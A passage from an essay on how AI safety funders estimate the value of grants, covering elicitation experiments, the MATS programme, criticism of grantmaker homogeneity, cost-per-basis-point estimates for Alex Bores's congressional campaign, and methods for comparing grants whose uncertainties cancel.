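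The six mostly ranked the documents in a similar order, but they disagreed greatly about how much more valuable some were than others. Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, meaning he valued his top document at about 126,000 times his bottom one. Leech's covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about four trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Individuals also contradicted themselves. Yagudin rated one document twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. That makes the first 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared them directly he said 33 times. In another case, the ratio between two documents was 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

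A funder needs only a ranking to choose between two projects that cost the same. Choosing between one project at $10 million and a hundred at $100,000 each requires knowing how many times more valuable the large project is than a small one, and these ratios were the unreliable part. Sempere suspected that the movement's funders were just as inconsistent.

This evidence is limited because the participants were judging research papers, not proposals, and had about five minutes for each one. Some weren't sure whether "value" meant counterfactual, total or Shapley value. Zhang commented that he has very little intuition about the impact of research unless he has thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on whether one specific thing happened, such as a funder making a better decision. Leech defended the enormous ratios. He thought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had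 100,000 times as many readers as a short wiki entry, was about an issue 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points, a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. That figure is the product of three guesses rather than a direct intuition about the two works.

Leech also suggested letting people discuss their biggest disagreements and then rate everything again. Sempere did so later in 2022, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, with Daniel Filan and one person who remained anonymous. This time they judged real grants, which were four years old and had some results to look at. (Sempere says there were nine grants but lists eight, worth about $4 million altogether. The ninth is apparently one to Michael Cohen and Dmitri Krasheninnikov, which he mentions later.)

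The participants were to estimate how much more good each grant had done than another, compared with what would have happened without the money. The procedure took each of them two or three hours:

1. They read about the grants for 10 to 30 minutes, with the help of a briefing that Sempere had written.
2. They estimated the values in two ways, once with the app and once by comparing each grant with a reference grant for its category, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.
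3. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
4. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates.

Many participants thought one grant accounted for most of the value. One of them initially credited GovAI with 71% of the total value, 3.3 times as much as the next grant. Participants widely agreed that some grants were close to worthless, but disagreed about how much harm, if any, the grants had done.

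Sempere was most surprised by how often the two methods disagreed when the same person used them on the same grant. Participants gave ranges they thought were 90% likely to contain the true value, but in many cases the ranges from the two methods didn't overlap, so at least one had to be wrong. If the ranges had been as reliable as participants believed, this would have happened at most 20% of the time.

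After the discussion, the six people's ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, apparently GovAI's, all six included the values from 48 to 54, on a scale where the grants together were worth about 100. But some of that overlap was due to very wide ranges. One person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and another's started at −16, allowing for the possibility that the grant had done harm.

Sempere calls the convergence a weak positive sign of accuracy. The participants may have learnt from each other or given way to whoever was most persuasive. A commenter on the first study had warned that discussion can also make funding more conservative, because people sometimes pay more attention to each other's criticism than to praise. Sempere's briefing also contained some of his own opinions. He wasn't much worried, reasoning that people who rely on an accurate opinion will still be accurate. Eli Lifland,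 a forecaster who commented on a draft, replied that Sempere naturally found the opinions accurate because they were his.

The data have other gaps. One of the six only read the notes of the discussion, another had used only one of the two methods, and some gave 80% ranges or single numbers instead of 90% ranges. Sempere also didn't make clear whether he wanted the grants' actual or expected values, which may explain why many of the ranges seemed too narrow to him. He thought a separate group should estimate the same grants without seeing the first group's answers. That would show whether different groups converge on the same values or people just converge on whatever their own group settles on.

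Such a check would take little staff time. The whole experiment took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or three to five hours per grant. Sempere guessed that the effective altruism movement made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that evaluating all of them this way would take between half and two full-time staff.

### MATS and the missing failures

Defenders of informed intuition can also point to grants made this way. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought there should be a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. It became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger's account of its growth from a first cohort of five fellows, with no permanent full-time staff, to several cohorts a year of around 100 people. MATS admits 4% to 7%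 of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

This value would have been hard to calculate in 2019. An estimator could have counted the first few fellows and guessed how much research they would do, but nearly all of the benefit came from later growth. To account for that growth, they would have needed the probability that a student project would become one of the field's main sources of staff, and the best evidence for that was probably the grantmaker's impression of the students.

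But the 80% figure overstates what MATS achieved, because a programme that rejects at least 93% of applicants can choose people who were likely to work in AI safety anyway.

MATS is also weak evidence that the funder is good at choosing. Suppose a funder makes 100 small, speculative grants, and 1% of plausible proposals will grow into something like MATS. A funder that picks at random among those proposals has a 63% chance of at least one such success. A skilled funder, whose picks are five times as likely to succeed, has a 99% chance. At least one success is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the skilled funder as with the random one. Exactly five successes would be about 60 times as likely.

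Nobody has published that kind of count. Coefficient has described more of its successes, but a list of successes doesn't show how many grants it took to produce them. Hazell believes the record is strong and says that many of the most impressive wins he knows of are too sensitive to describe. He admits that he is asking readers to trust him, and suggests that anyone considering the career ask grantmakers privately for more examples.

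Failures are even harder to find out about. 80,000 Hours has heard from grantmakers who regret particular grants. Some regret decisions based on poor judgement or faulty research. Others regret grants that did harm, such as advocacy that caused a political backlash, or low-quality research that discredited a promising approach. The review doesn't give the number of these grants or their total cost. It argues that a failed grant isn't necessarily a waste, because the best philanthropy takes calculated risks. This is reasonable, but it means no single failure can count against a grantmaker's judgement, so the missing totals matter more.

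The Long-Term Future Fund published most of its grants, so outsiders can at least see what it paid for. Asya Bergal, who was preparing to step down as its chair in 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that her best guess was that the fund had done a good deal of good. She thought a number of its grants had been "great" and credited it with being among the first to make small grants to individuals. That year, a reader asked how many people funded to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later. The fund had no public figures, but its own light checks suggested that the grants were often useful, and it was arranging evaluations with outside groups to reduce bias.

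Funders could also learn by comparing their decisions. A commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal for recruits, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), asked whether quick, common-sense grantmaking like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's works or does more harm than good. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that Coefficient was also happy to support many of that fund's latest grantees. In some other cases, the grantmaker knew of specific information against the project and wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same choice. If the two funders recorded where they disagreed and checked the results three years later, they would find out whether Coefficient's longer investigations predict which teams deliver.

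### Are the grantmakers too much alike?

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a long criticism of the people who decide these grants by intuition. He had a personal stake, because every large AI safety funder he had approached had turned his group down, and it had run out of money.

He reviewed the public profiles of the staff who handle AI safety grants at five funders. He found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15% of one, which gave a total of five advocacy experts, against 19 people with a background in research. That ratio of almost four to one was close to his estimate that American AI governance employs three researchers for every advocate. He concluded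 that researchers were funding what they found familiar.

The ratio falls to about two to one if all five borderline cases count as advocates instead of researchers. More importantly, the match between staff and spending doesn't show that one causes the other. A funder that has good reasons to believe in research will both hire researchers and pay for research.

In the rejection letter he published, Open Philanthropy gave another explanation. Donations to lobbying organisations get less favourable tax treatment, so money for them is scarce and the bar is especially high. Open Philanthropy also wrote that several other groups were now doing great work, and that it doubted his group's political aptitude. He objected that the letter contained no scores and did not define political aptitude. One commenter was wary simply because every other major funder had turned the group down, and added that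 funders have strong reasons not to criticise a group in public.

He also complained that hardly anyone on these teams had worked in ordinary philanthropy. Most had moved into grantmaking from AI safety research or effective altruism groups, so they had learnt the job from each other. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had acknowledged the risk of relying on "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". The method depends on combining separate perspectives, so this insulation is a more serious problem for it than a shortage of lobbyists. Funders had begun to hire for political experience by the time he made these complaints. Open Philanthropy took on a governance expert in April 2025 and Longview advertised for a policy specialist that June, but he thought these steps were too little and too late.

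His main remedy was a written scoring system, which grantmakers could overrule if they wrote down why. He had spent five years running grant rounds for homelessness services, where a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and he replied with a list of foundations that publish theirs. Another grantmaker worried that if meetings counted towards the score, advocacy groups would hold useless ones to raise it. He replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings.

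Research on expertise partly supports him. *Expertise* notes that Paul Meehl and others found that simple formulas beat experts in many fields, mostly ones where the conditions for good intuition are missing. But researchers could show this only because they knew how the cases had turned out. A funder could similarly test a scoring system against whether teams delivered, and the system might well do better than gut feeling. The funder couldn't test, though, whether eight points for congressional meetings and three for published papers is the right balance for reducing risk.

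Grantmakers are better placed to choose between projects within a category than to choose the best category. Within a category, they can compare teams that are trying to do similar things, and they eventually see which of the teams they funded succeed. Choosing the best category requires a view about what lowers the risk, and nobody gets feedback on that. The critic's last argument assumed the opposite. He argued that grantmakers who can't estimate even the order of magnitude of a grant's effect don't know enough to choose between individual projects, so they might as well pick the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy, and fund every plausible proposal in it.

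## What the calculations can still be used for

Grantmakers who can't say how much risk a grant removes may still be able to tell which of two grants removes more. A calculation can help them compare the two even if its absolute figures are badly wrong.

Michael Dickens, who told Trazzi that rough estimates are underrated, linked to one of his own, which compares ordinary animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models' answers treat animals. Within three hours, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the test had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed, which makes it look about ten times as cost-effective. Nobody would have noticed the error if Dickens had written only that the test seemed good value.

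### A unit for unlike grants

The adviser who keeps his most important figures private, and who thinks most people choose such numbers badly, has published his method for comparing very different kinds of donations. He puts them all on one scale, where the expected value of the future is 100 and its value if the Sun exploded now is 0. Raising the expected value from 100 to 101 is a 1% improvement. His unit of cost-effectiveness is a 1% improvement for every $5 billion. The $5 billion is arbitrary, and he chose it because many decent opportunities then score between 1 and 20.

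Suppose AI takeover has a 40% probability and would leave the future worthless. Lowering that probability by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 60% to 61%, which raises the future's expected value by 1/60, or 1.67%. A grant that scores 1 only by reducing takeover risk therefore costs about $83 million per basis point.

Unlike basis points, the unit also counts improvements to the future in worlds where no takeover happens. Its drawback is that scores depend on the baseline. For someone who puts the chance of takeover at 80%, lowering it by one percentage point counts as a 5% improvement, three times as much as for someone who puts it at 40%.

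His illustrative inputs, some of them placeholders, give these scores:

| Use of the money | Score | Price of a basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar, 2021 | 0.0025 | $20 billion |
| Zhang's prices, 2021 | 0.3 to 0.9 | $100 million to $300 million |
| AI safety non-profits, next dollar | 1 | $125 million |
| $50 million political fund, average dollar | 5 | $17 million |
| Alex Bores's campaign for Congress, next dollar | 75 | $1.1 million |

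For the last row, he supposes that a victory for Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, would improve the future by 0.25%, and that another $1 million would raise his chance of winning by 6 percentage points. The expected improvement is 6% of 0.25%, or 0.015%. A grant that scores 1 achieves 0.0002% with the same money, so the donation scores 75. (The price in the table assumes that all of the benefit comes from a lower risk of takeover.)

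A foundation with $10 million couldn't have bought anything at that price, because nobody could legally give the campaign more than $7,000. The adviser therefore sets different standards for different kinds of money, because small donors' political money is much scarcer than large donors' charitable money.

### From a donation to an election to a basis point

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, published a much fuller calculation on the day Bores announced his campaign. The seat was safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning it and worked out the price of raising that chance by one percentage point:

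| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% |
| Advertising cost of one more vote | $300 |
| Price of one percentage point ($300,000 divided by 1.6) | $190,000 |
| The same, if early money is worth twice as much | $95,000 |
| The same, if opponents' reaction cancels a tenth of the benefit | $105,000 |

Early donations are worth more because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look like they could win. Neyman thought donations made on the first day were worth 2.5 times as much as donations made in 2026, which brings the price down to $85,000.

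He made four more guesses to get from the election to existential risk. The risk differs by 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government makes generally wise decisions about AI. Congress accounts for a tenth of the government's influence. Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. Half of Bores's effect would come from other routes, such as a later job in the cabinet, so the total doubles. Multiplying these together gives 0.02%, or 2 basis points.

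If the equivalent of a whole victory costs $8.5 million to $10.5 million, a basis point costs $4.3 million to $5.3 million, just under the $5.4 million at which Sempere tells funders to pay eagerly. A commenter on Neyman's post did the same division and thought the result looked fantastic compared with Zhang's $100 million. The commenter added that public calculations this thorough are "vanishingly rare".

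The adviser and Neyman differ much more about the effect of a victory than about its cost. The adviser's placeholders imply a price of $167,000 per percentage point, less than twice Neyman's, but his 0.25% is equivalent to 15 basis points for a victory, compared with Neyman's 2.

Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the first half of the model with ranges instead of single numbers. By far the most important input was the cost of a vote. Neyman had started from $100, based partly on numbers he had heard experts mention, and tripled it because the race would be well funded and New York is expensive. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking at research on campaign spending and found this estimate reasonable, but he gave it a 50% credible interval whose top was ten times its bottom. His interval for the cost of raising the chance of winning by one percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000.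 If a victory is worth exactly 2 basis points, each basis point costs $1.8 million to $19 million, and Sempere's threshold lies well inside that range.

Dickens thought the best way to improve the model would be to spend another five to ten hours on the cost of a vote. He left the question of how the election affects the risk for later.

### What the election could test

In April 2026, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30%. He also estimated that $3,500 would now gain about five votes, down from twelve, and raise that chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is up to $350,000 per percentage point, or $17.5 million per basis point if a victory is still worth 2 basis points. He changed his estimates because early money no longer had its extra value, a close result looked 1.5 times as likely, and heavy spending by everyone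 had made each further dollar about 2.5 times less useful.

Neyman also thought a victory had become more valuable. A win would have shown other politicians that they could survive attacks by Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC that had targeted the candidate. (Super PACs can spend freely but can't coordinate with a candidate.) Neyman didn't estimate how much value this added. For a donation in April to be as good value as one in October, a victory would have had to be worth 7 or 8 basis points.

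Bores lost the primary on 23 June, as reported in CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Lasher got about 39.1% of the vote and Bores 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. If 90,000 people voted, as Neyman had expected, Lasher won by about 4,600 votes.

The result is only a weak test of the forecast. A month after the campaign began, one prediction market gave Bores a 10.5% chance, about half of Neyman's figure. His defeat was 1.12 times as likely under the market's forecast as under Neyman's. It would take 80 or 90 races with the same disagreement before the results typically favoured one forecaster by 20 to 1.

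One race can't show the cost of a vote either, because nobody knows how many votes Bores would have got with less money. But researchers can estimate that cost by randomising leaflets or comparing many campaigns. It is harder to estimate how much opposition a donation provokes. Our Town Downtown reports that super PACs with ties to tech and AI companies spent an estimated $27 million, but that total doesn't show how much of the spending was a response to Bores's fundraising.

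No election could test the estimate of 2 basis points. If Bores had won, people could have counted the extra federal money for AI safety research, which Neyman expected to be around $50 million a year. They could also have seen whether he became a senator, which Neyman gave a 4% chance. But they would never have observed whether Congress had become 2% better on AI, or how that affected the risk.

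### Inputs that cancel

A donor choosing between two fellowships that produce similar researchers doesn't need to know how much risk one researcher removes, because both estimates use that number and any error in it cancels when they are compared.

The gain can be large. With four inputs each uncertain by a factor of 5, one grant must look 95 times as good as another for 75% confidence, but sharing some of the inputs lowers that figure:

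| Inputs shared, out of four | How many times better a grant must look |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| One | 52 |
| Two | 25 |
| Three | 10 |

A factor of ten is still large, but the comparison becomes useful when the remaining input is also fairly well known. If each fellowship's cost per new researcher is uncertain only by a factor of 1.5, one fellowship has to look just 1.8 times as good as the other.

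Neyman used this to advise people who might want a government job. Donations are public, and he suspected that the administration held gifts to Democrats against applicants. He measured both the benefit and the harm of donating in "milliBoreses", each equal to a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance that Bores wins. Giving to Bores and to the occasional similar candidate would do about 2 milliBoreses of good. He thought a donation had a 10% chance of keeping a technical researcher out of a government job they would otherwise have got. If the researcher has a 10% chance of seeking such a job and would do 3% as much good there as Bores in Congress, the expected harm is 0.3 milliBoreses, so the researcher should donate. This conclusion is the same whether a Bores victory removes 2 basis points of catastrophic risk or 15.

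Neyman also compared the two halves of a $7,000 donation. The campaign could spend only the first $3,500 on the primary and had to return the rest if Bores lost. But the second half counted in the early fundraising totals, and at least half the value of early money came from impressing possible endorsers. With an 80% chance of a refund, each dollar of the second half cost 20 cents on average and did at least half as much good as a dollar of the first. Neyman concluded that the second half was more than twice as cost-effective as the first, which few donors would have guessed. This comparison doesn't depend on the cost of a vote.

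### Climate grants

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has built its climate programme around such comparisons. Its *How we think about expected impact in climate philanthropy* (2023) follows a typical advocacy grant through four steps. The chance that nobody else would have funded the grant might be 20% or 60%, a factor of 3. The effect of the advocacy on policy, the effect of the policy at home and its spread to the rest of the world are each uncertain by a factor of 10, so the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3,000.

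That would be right only if all four guesses were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the factor is about 63, which is still too large for judging a grant on its own.

Founders Pledge therefore compares grants with each other. In its example, one imaginary organisation campaigns for carbon removal in Europe and another supports advanced geothermal energy in the United States. Both use advocacy, which Founders Pledge thinks multiplies a donation's effect by between 5 and 20, and both try to make a new technology cheaper. Since these multipliers apply equally to both, the choice depends on where the organisations differ, such as how promising each technology is.

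This works well in climate because both grants aim to avoid emissions. A safety fellowship and a lobbying campaign have no such shared output. The baseline risk may cancel out when their estimates are compared, but the values of a trained researcher and a law are separate guesses, and both stay in the ratio. In global health, Coefficient Giving uses economists' research on how people value health and income to compare raising 100,000 incomes by 10% for a year with preventing 1,000 cases of tuberculosis, but nobody has found a similar way to compare researchers with laws.

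Founders Pledge recommends its tools for "high-but-not-maximal" uncertainty, where people know what drives impact but not how strongly. But some disputes in AI safety are about whether a whole type of work helps at all. A funder that only compares fellowships with each other could choose the best one every year without finding out whether fellowships help.

### Smaller jobs

A funder can rule out a bad proposal by calculating what it would achieve if every step worked. Suppose a residential school wants $10 million to train eight people. Even if all eight went on to careers in AI governance that they wouldn't otherwise have had, each career would cost $1.25 million. Neyman's admittedly wild guess is that fellowships can create one for $500,000 to $1 million. Unless the eight are exceptional, the funder can decline without estimating how many will succeed or what a career is worth. Passing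 this test isn't enough to justify a grant, because almost any proposal looks good when the funder assumes every step works.

A calculation can also show which input determines the answer. One published model compares general alignment research with research on making an aligned AI good for animals. The cost of solving alignment, which might be anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, makes no difference to the comparison. The animal research comes out 2.7 times as good for animals, partly because early work in a new area attracts more people and money. Without that effect, general alignment research comes out 1.5 times as good. Studying how new fields grow would therefore help settle the question.

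Founders Pledge has a tool that does this for whole sets of grants. It simulates thousands of ways the world might be and finds which uncertainties determine whether one set beats another, so researchers know what to study next. In its example, two sets differ in five grants. Learning more about one broad strategy, changing how people think about climate policy, matters about ten times as much to the choice as learning more about any of the technologies.

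Grantmakers already use calculations for smaller questions, such as conference attendance or a bill's chances of passing. Breaking a bill's chances into steps can correct a misleading impression. Neyman explains that in New York, a bill gets a vote only if legislative leaders schedule one. A popular bill might have a 90% chance of passing if it comes to a vote but only a 30% chance of getting one, so its overall chance is 27%. A grantmaker who has only counted supporters would be far too optimistic, and might pay for more public campaigning when the sponsor needs help getting the leaders to schedule a vote.

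Forecasts like these can also build up a record if people write down numbers. Neyman wrote in October 2025 that New York's governor would "likely" sign Bores's AI safety bill and that negotiations might weaken it first. The bill became law that December in an altered form. Because "likely" could mean 60% or 95%, nobody can score that prediction the way they can score his 20% for the primary. A grantmaker who makes 30 grants a year and records three forecasts for each, such as whether the team will hire a director by June, would have 90 to check within a year or two and could see from them how well she predicts what teams do.

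### A fellowship or a policy group

Suppose a funder has $2 million and two applicants. One is a fellowship that would train 40 people for careers in AI safety. The other is a policy group that would campaign for a law requiring outside audits of AI companies. All the figures are invented, though the cost and value of a career are roughly in line with Neyman's guesses.

| | Fellowship | Policy group |
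|---|---|---|
| What the grant changes | 10% of the 40 fellows take up a career they otherwise wouldn't | The law is 4 percentage points more likely to pass |
| Uncertainty of that input | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 3 |
| Risk removed | 0.05 basis points per career | 10 basis points if the law passes |
| Uncertainty of that input | Factor of 5 | Factor of 5 |
| Estimate | 0.2 basis points | 0.4 basis points |

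By calculation, the policy group is twice as good. But the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 13, so the group has only a 57% chance of being better. (A funder who compares means would favour it by about six to one, but only because its inputs are vaguer.)

The grantmaker intuitively prefers the fellowship. Its director has run three good programmes, and former fellows speak well of her. The policy group's founder is new to the legislature, and two people who work there doubt he will get meetings with anyone influential. These are good reasons to expect the fellowship to run smoothly, but they don't help the grantmaker judge whether four more people in the field are worth more than a small chance of getting a law passed.

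To use both, the grantmaker adjusts the 4 percentage points to reflect her impression of the founder. If she thinks this group would add only 1.5 percentage points, its estimate falls to 0.15 basis points, slightly below the fellowship's. She then has to leave the founder out of her overall judgement, or she will count her impression of him twice.

She can also drop basis points altogether. The table values the law at as much as 200 careers, since 10 divided by 0.05 is 200. The fellowship produces four careers, so the policy group has to add 2 percentage points to match it. Other views about the law give other break-even points:

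| Careers that the law is worth | Percentage points the group must add |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 200 | 2 |
| 400 | 1 |

She can't find out which row is right by investigating, and the values of the law and of a career account for nearly 80% of the uncertainty in the comparison. The group's effect on the vote accounts for most of the rest, and she can investigate that. She could ask the committee chair's staff whether the bill will get a hearing, ask the sponsor whether he wants the group's help, and find out whether another organisation is already doing the same work. If the answers suggest that the group would add half a percentage point, the law would have to be worth 800 careers to justify funding the group, and she can fund the fellowship without working out exactly how many careers the law is worth. More research on the fellows' careers is less likely to change her mind, because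 she already knows that input to within a factor of 1.5.

If the answers put her estimate near 2 percentage points, she could give the policy group $400,000 to try for a hearing and hold back the rest. If the group doesn't get a hearing, the remaining $1.6 million would still pay for 32 fellows.
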